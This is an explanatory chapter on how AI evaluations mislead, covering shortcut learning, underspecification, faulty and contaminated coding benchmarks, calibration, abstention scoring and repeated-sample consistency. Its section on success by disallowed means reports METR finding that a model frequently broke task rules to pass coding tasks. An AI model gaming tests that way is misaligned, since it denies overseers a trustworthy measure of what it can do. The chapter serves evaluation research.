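The training data did little to push the models beyond the word-overlap shortcut. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis. It had been trained on many passives that did not, and may have learned a new shortcut. All four models are long outdated, so these scores don't show how often current models use the same shortcuts.

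### Underspecification

A dataset like MNLI does not fully determine which rule a model will learn. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

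In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on in-distribution data. An in-distribution test can confirm that a model is one of these, but it cannot show whether the model has learned the intended rule.

With underspecification, a sound model would score just as well as one that relies on a shortcut, so which one training finds depends on chance. In other cases, the shortcut gives the highest score. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion that they suspect is cancerous. A model that uses the ink will score higher than one that ignores it, so every training run is pushed toward the shortcut.

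Researchers can detect underspecification by training the same model several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and comparing the results on unusual data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They found no clear correlation between a copy's score on ordinary photographs and its score on the distorted ones.

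Medical models showed a similar but less certain pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera type had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference ($p=0.007$). Copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in their accuracy within individual skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation. Only one of the four skin types they checked showed some sign of a real difference ($p=0.03$).

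Models with similar scores can also have different social biases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then measured how much closer each version placed a profession to "a woman" than to "a man". The correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

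The 100 BERT models trained on MNLI also differ in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes earlier work that split the models into two groups by how well they did on HANS and found that the groups lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings that fit the training data well, and the settings between these two basins fit it less well.

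Few developers can afford to train a large language model 50 times. They can repeat only the cheaper last stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues did, but this misses any variation that arises earlier. A buyer who has only one finished model cannot measure how much results vary between training runs, but can still test that model on unusual data. A published result for a model from another run may not apply to the buyer's.

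### Hidden subgroups

A model can also fail on one part of the familiar data while the average stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. Its recall on 643 fractures was 98.1%, so it missed about 12. Of these fractures, 38 were subtle ones, and it found only 90% of them, missing about 4. The overall recall is an average weighted by the size of each group:

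$$R=\frac{38}{643}R_{\text{subtle}}+\frac{605}{643}R_{\text{other}}$$

Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses. Even if the model had missed all 38 of them, its overall recall would have been about 93%.

The same researchers found a more serious example in a model for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. A hospital would want the model for untreated cases, which can be fatal.

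A radiologist discovered this by looking through the model's errors and noticing that X-rays without drains recurred among them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two other ways to find such groups. Experts can label likely subgroups in advance, but this is slow and misses any group they don't think of. A program can also cluster the test images by the model's hidden states and compare the clusters' error rates. When the researchers tried this on the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters did not separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

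*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a machine takes the image. These differences can still cause errors, but the hidden states may no longer separate the affected images. Hospital records often omit these differences too. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that training methods for improving a model's performance on its worst group generally need the groups to be specified.

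Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find some with poor results by chance, especially small ones. With 38 subtle fractures, one extra miss lowers recall by 2.6 percentage points. A poor result found by searching subgroups therefore needs to be confirmed on new cases.

### Contaminated and faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has had both leaked answers and faulty tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers filter bad problems out of a larger benchmark. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and writes a change that must pass tests the model cannot see.

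In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

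About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The audit's 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to those, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving.

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, raises scores instead. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. To test for contamination, it used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model rated how much specific detail they recalled. All three could reproduce parts of the official solution or the exact wording of the description for some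 problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them in its prompts, so a further judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

Recall of this kind proves that a model has seen a problem, but not how much that raised its score. Because faulty tests lower the score while contamination raises it, nobody can recover the right score by subtracting a known error. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

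OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers judged 249 of those tasks (34.1%) to be broken, while AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% to be broken. If the human reviewers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. A model can pass a broken task because some tests accept an incomplete fix.

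### Success by disallowed means

A model can also pass a valid test by breaking the test's rules. Evaluators then have to decide how to count the run, and that decision can matter more than any of their measurements. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected disallowed methods more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate depended on how it scored those runs:

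| Treatment of disallowed runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three legitimate successes, four failures and three disallowed runs. Its success rate is 30% if the disallowed runs count as failures, 43% if the evaluator excludes them and 60% if they count as successes. The task falls within the model's 50% time horizon only under the last rule.

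None of the rules gives a clean measure of ability. A disallowed success does not show whether the model could have completed the task properly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not demonstrate. Leaving the runs out removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged the model's overall ability from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

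The final score cannot reveal this problem, so evaluators have to examine what the model did during each run. They will still undercount disallowed runs, because any they miss look like ordinary successes under all three rules. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models break the rules. If so, the rate depends partly on the test.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests change the input in a controlled way and check whether the output responds as it should. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues organised them into a method called CheckList in 2020, modelled on the way programmers test software. For each skill that a task requires, such as handling negation, an evaluator writes three types of test. Here is how they might look for a model that decides whether a restaurant review is positive:

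- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. "The food was not good" should come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing "Paris" with "Rome", and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "The waiter was rude" should not make the review more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require the right answer to the original input, so evaluators can run them on large amounts of unlabelled text. For example, an evaluator can rename a database column and ask the same question again. Passing invariance tests doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, because a model that calls every review positive passes all of them.

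In the same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which small changes to an example usually do alter the right answer. The evaluator then counts how many complete sets the model gets right. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that relies on word overlap predicts "entailment" both times. Over many such pairs, its accuracy is 50% on individual examples but 0% on complete pairs.

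Researchers now apply similar tests to current language models by rewording benchmark questions. *The Wording Effect* (2026) changes each problem's wording, tone, sentence order and the names of the things in it, and checks that the correct answer stays the same. The answer to one problem is 188 mm in every version, but when the sentences were rearranged, Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

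*The Wording Effect* counts changes in both directions, since rewording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and after rewording it fails 8 of those but solves 5 that it had missed. Its score falls only from 80 to 77, but 13 results have changed. Some of those might have changed anyway, because language models often choose their words partly at random. Running the original questions a second time would show how many results change without rewording.

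*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that randomly changing words in a prompt reduced accuracy in all seven models it tested, although the smallest model's drop could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell by 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, relative to each model's accuracy on the original prompts. A relative drop of 22.3% would take a model from 80% correct to 62%. Polite wording did not help most of the models.

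Even changes in layout can affect how results rank. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses 15 kinds of alteration and reports the correlation between the rankings before and after each one, where 1 means the order did not change. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the correlation was 0.82 for typos but only 0.63 for altered line breaks.

A drop in accuracy on altered questions counts against the model only if those questions are still fair. A random change can remove a word that a person would also need. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore starts from 100 school maths problems, each with a single numerical answer, and screens every altered version before using it. The screening matters most for the heaviest changes, where it is easy to blame the model for an error caused by a damaged question.

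### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) provides the best evidence in favour of ordinary test scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models of many kinds and tested each one on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. On most of the datasets, models that did better on one also did better on the other. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. For satellite images taken in later years, a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation.

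The line is straight only after a transformation. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, a model that scores 90% on familiar data would score 78% on unfamiliar data, and one that scores 98% would score 94%. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot on unfamiliar data, but the loss is predictable and the better model stays ahead. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line. If this always held, developers could choose between models by their scores on familiar data alone.

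The relation between scores on familiar and new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found one exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it, and averaging over ten training runs did not help. The relation was also weaker for CIFAR-10 pictures with a certain kind of random noise, and for one way of dividing a set of wildlife photographs.

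Models that score higher on familiar data can even score lower on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than 5. The researchers mislabelled some digits and used colours that partly predicted the label. In the out-of-distribution test, the labels were correct and colour predicted them less well. When few training labels were wrong, models that scored higher on familiar data also scored higher on the new data, but when many were wrong, they scored lower. Wrong labels had the same effect on satellite images if the models trained until they fitted every label, but not if the researchers stopped training early.

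These results are compatible with those of the 100 BERT models, which scored nearly the same on MNLI but not on HANS. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, including some trained on 1% of the data. The BERT models' MNLI scores all lay within 1.2 percentage points of each other, so the models differed too little in quality to show a trend. The new data also differed, since a fresh collection of similar pictures is a little harder overall, whereas McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to defeat a particular shortcut. An ordinary test score is therefore a reasonable way to choose between a weak model and a strong one for slightly different data, but a poor way to choose between two strong models when the concern is a known shortcut or a new hospital.

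Adding one out-of-distribution test may not settle the matter either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) asks whether language models that do well on one such test also do well on others, once their in-distribution scores are taken into account. The appropriate measure is a partial correlation. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between two out-of-distribution tests, and $r_{10}$ and $r_{20}$ are their correlations with the in-distribution score, it equals

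$$r_{12\cdot 0}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{10}r_{20}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{10}^2)(1-r_{20}^2)}}$$

Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.9 with the in-distribution score and at 0.81 with each other. Despite this high correlation between the tests, their partial correlation controlling for the in-distribution score is 0. Among models with the same in-distribution score, a good result on one test would not make a good result on the other more likely.

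## What can outputs show besides correctness?

An evaluator without access to a model's activations can still measure more than its accuracy. The model's text, token probabilities and repeated samples show how confident it is, when it declines to answer and how much its answers vary between runs.

### Calibration

A model's confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1. An evaluator can compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model to state it, or sample several answers and take the fraction that agree. A model is calibrated if its answers with confidence $c$ are right a fraction $c$ of the time. For a calibrated weather forecaster, it rains on about 30% of the days with a predicted 30% chance of rain.

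Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short of this. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, compares the share of right answers in each bin with the bin's mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps weighted by the number of answers, is 0.10.

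The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At confidence 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, and the first 100 answers average 0.25. The other 100 average 0.24, so the Brier score for all 200 is 0.245.

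Now suppose the model attaches a confidence of 0.65 to all 200 answers. Exactly 65% (130) are right, so the ECE is 0, but the confidence is now useless for deciding which answers to check. The table compares both cases with a corrected version that lowers 0.9 to 0.7. The AUROC measures how well low confidence predicts failure.

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
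| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The constant does better than the original values even on the Brier score, which penalises both miscalibration and failure to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The original values separate them slightly, but their overconfidence worsens the score more than this separation improves it. The corrected values have the best Brier score because they keep the separation and remove the overconfidence.

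ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If 80 of the answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 60, mean confidence and accuracy in one wide bin would both be 0.75, so ECE would be 0. Splitting the answers into two bins would show a gap of 0.2 in each.

Language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would lower the average negative log-probability of its training text, further training would make that change. A model with no such improvement left is calibrated in a weak sense. Later training can make calibration worse. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on rewards for its answers,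 and less so afterwards.

Calibration errors can be large. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.318 for a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, so the model's confidence was informative, but many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

A model's stated confidence can be worse than uninformative. Mason and Anand asked models about common facts, surprising truths, plausible inventions, obvious inventions and things nobody could know, and found that stated confidence had AUROCs well below 0.5. It was highest for the plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72, but only if the questions contained a similar share of plausible inventions.

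Token probabilities did better in the same experiments. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy of a model's token probabilities is 0 if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length. No combination of text features exceeded 0.70. When a supervisor could check only 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, choosing them by entropy gave results 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points better than choosing them by text features. Citations were an exception, because the models produced invented ones with more certainty than real ones.

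### Risk and coverage

Evaluating a model that sometimes says "I don't know" requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If every answer has a confidence score, an evaluator can discard the answers below a threshold, raise the threshold step by step and plot risk against coverage.

For the 200 answers above, keeping everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 35%. Keeping only the answers with a confidence of 0.9 gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 30%. If every answer had a confidence of 0.65, halving the coverage would mean discarding answers at random, which would leave the risk at about 35%. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so lowering the confidence of the 0.9 answers to 0.7 doesn't change it. A company that can tolerate a risk of 5% can use the curve to find the share of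 questions it could let the model answer.

A model that determines when to abstain gives one point instead of a curve. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their argument, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns can be calculated from the paper's figures.

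| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When told that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and reached 21.8% accuracy, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Assuming its original answers stayed the same, about 9% of its additional answers were right, compared with 43% of its original ones, so it had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

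A model can also abstain too often. *CalibraRL* checks for this by sampling several responses to each question. If some responses are "I don't know" but most of the others are correct, the model probably didn't need to abstain.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, argue that grading helps explain why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. Their account begins with pretraining. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, a model that has learned how such sentences usually continue may still complete "was born on" with a date, which will almost certainly be wrong.

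They make this precise by relating writing to classification. Any language model can serve as a classifier of statements, by counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of the two. Even if the training text contains no errors, the share of false statements among those the model generates satisfies

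$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, the second term is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

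This does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it is not calibrated in the sense of the theorem. Developers could train a model to behave more like this after pretraining, but they usually compare models by accuracy. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average.

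The remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering pay only above a confidence of $t$, set $L/(1+L)=t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive.

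*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a well-calibrated model gets the best expected score by answering when its confidence is at least $t$ and abstaining otherwise. An overconfident model that follows the same rule can lose points. At $t=0.75$, the model in the earlier example would answer all 100 questions, because its confidence is 0.9 on each. With one point for each of its 70 right answers and three points off for each of its 30 wrong ones, it would score $70-3\times30=-20$, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

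Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favors models that abstain more, and a low one favors models that guess more. If it is stated, a good model can adjust, and evaluators can check whether it abstains more as the penalty rises.

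They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows mean scores without and with this agreement check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric with no penalty | Score, rubric with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
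| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy when there was no rubric, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every score under the open rubrics. The improvement in the middle column is less impressive than it looks because, with no penalty, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The check also improved scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough to reward this kind of caution. Telling the models about the penalty mainly tests whether they can adapt.

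At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, even though the prompt included the scoring rule for errors.

### Objections and adoption

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question, so questions without one are closer to real use. But an operator can state a penalty on the users' behalf. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach by describing the payoffs in the prompt and leaving the model unmodified. Kalai and colleagues also admit that right, wrong and abstain are crude categories. An answer such as "Probably 1932" fits none of them well, and a wrong digit in a phone number may matter more than one in a trivia quiz.

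Wei Xing, an academic, raises a commercial objection in an article on ScienceAlert. He argues that companies have reasons to keep their models guessing regardless of what benchmarks reward, because users want confident answers and estimating confidence takes extra computation. The agreement check, for example, calls the model three times for each question instead of once.

It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from incentives. A model may invent an answer because training rewarded guessing or because it cannot retrieve the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory of Kalai and colleagues doesn't separate these causes empirically. Its experiment compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

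Developers can change the incentive during training as well as in the final test. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model give an answer and a confidence, and subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the point for a right answer. One might worry that a model would deliberately give wrong answers with a confidence of 0, which has no squared error. But if a model states its true probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

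$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which rises with $p$. The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating an honest confidence.

Few benchmarks reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of the older benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but developers often quote only the accuracy score.

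Some evaluations penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The company Artificial Analysis uses the same rule in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from late 2025. A 50% threshold may be reasonable for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose, so a single fixed penalty cannot suit every use.

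*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests abstention directly. Its questions concern invented things, events after the model's training data ends, or hard-to-find information, or they depend on a text the model hasn't received. It measures calibration only on questions the model answers, so a model can't improve its score by attaching a confidence of 0 to every "I don't know".

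Calibration error is not a substitute for such tests because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gives only wrong answers and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, the calibration error was above 70% for most models. A model that is right 15% of the time and always states 85% confidence has a calibration error of 70%.

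### Agreement between repeated samples

When a model is guessing, its answers often change from one sample to the next. Comparing their exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement. If the question is when a bridge opened, for example, "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning.

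1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second model can judge. Six answers might mean 1932, three 1934 and one 1923.
3. Estimate the probability of each group $C$, either from the token probabilities or simply from its share of the samples: here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

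$$SE=-\sum_C p(C)\ln p(C)=0.90$$

If all ten answers had meant 1932 in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy would be 0, while the entropy over the exact wordings would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in *Nature* in 2024 on five sets of questions and six open models. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for asking a model whether its own answer was true. The models are now outdated, but the method doesn't depend on them. With the shares from step 3, it also works on models that return only text. Its main drawback is the extra sampling. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that probes can avoid this sampling by predicting semantic entropy from hidden states.

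Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time. If all ten samples give the same wrong year, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all gave the right year. It can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers, such as "Name a city in France".

The agreement check on SimpleQA roughly shows how common repeated errors are. Subtracting each model's score at a penalty of 1 from its accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Without a rubric, the check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, so about a third of their errors remained. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell only from 30% to 20%. That model had already declined about a third of the questions, which may have removed many of the guesses that the check would have caught. Some of the remaining errors may be two different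 wrong answers that the model judged consistent.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) draws a similar distinction by varying the prompt instead of resampling. Individual answers changed a lot with the wording even when overall accuracy stayed stable. The researchers conclude that many hallucinations are random guesses rather than persistent misconceptions. Sampling more answers can expose a guess, but detecting a persistent misconception requires a reference answer or other outside evidence.

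### Success in every attempt

Average success also doesn't show how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose two models try each of 100 tasks eight times. Model A has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, while Model B always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
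| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one success in eight | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Tasks with eight successes in eight | 17% | 80% |

Researchers call the measure in the second row pass@k and the one in the last row pass^k, where $k$ is the number of attempts. If someone can check the results and keep the best, as with a program that has good tests, pass@k is more relevant and model A is better. For an agent that issues refunds to customers, a failure may be costly even if the next attempt would have succeeded, so pass^k matters more. Model B's failures are also easier to manage, because a company can learn which 20 tasks to give to a person.

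The average alone leaves pass^k wide open. If $p_j$ is the chance of success on task $j$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all tasks, independent attempts give

$$\bar p^{\,k}\;\le\;\text{mean}(p_j^k)\;\le\;\bar p$$

Model A is at the lower limit and model B at the upper one. To estimate pass^k from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, an evaluator calculates the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

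$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts contain only successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row ($k=3$) is 47%. Cubing 0.8 would give 51%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average because the observed success rate is uncertain.

The measure became popular with τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. The same calculation works for small changes to the input, using $k$ rewordings of a question instead of $k$ repetitions.

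### Reporting several measures

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), released by Stanford researchers in 2022, was an early attempt to report such measures together. It tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and, where possible, measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each task. A reader could see, for example, that an accurate model was poorly calibrated on the same questions.

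HELM has since grown to hundreds of evaluations, and most readers see only a summary. Its main leaderboard in mid-2025, HELM Capabilities, covered five benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues found that four of them gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". The fifth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10. An unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so inventing an answer may score higher than admitting ignorance. Outside this leaderboard, HELM has a bias test with some questions for which "I don't know" is the right answer, such as which of two people seen running from an explosion planted the bomb.

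Developers have mostly reported the same kinds of scores as the leaderboards. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench, which are usually scored by accuracy or pass rate. Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 measures more than these scores do, but it is only one measure in one report.

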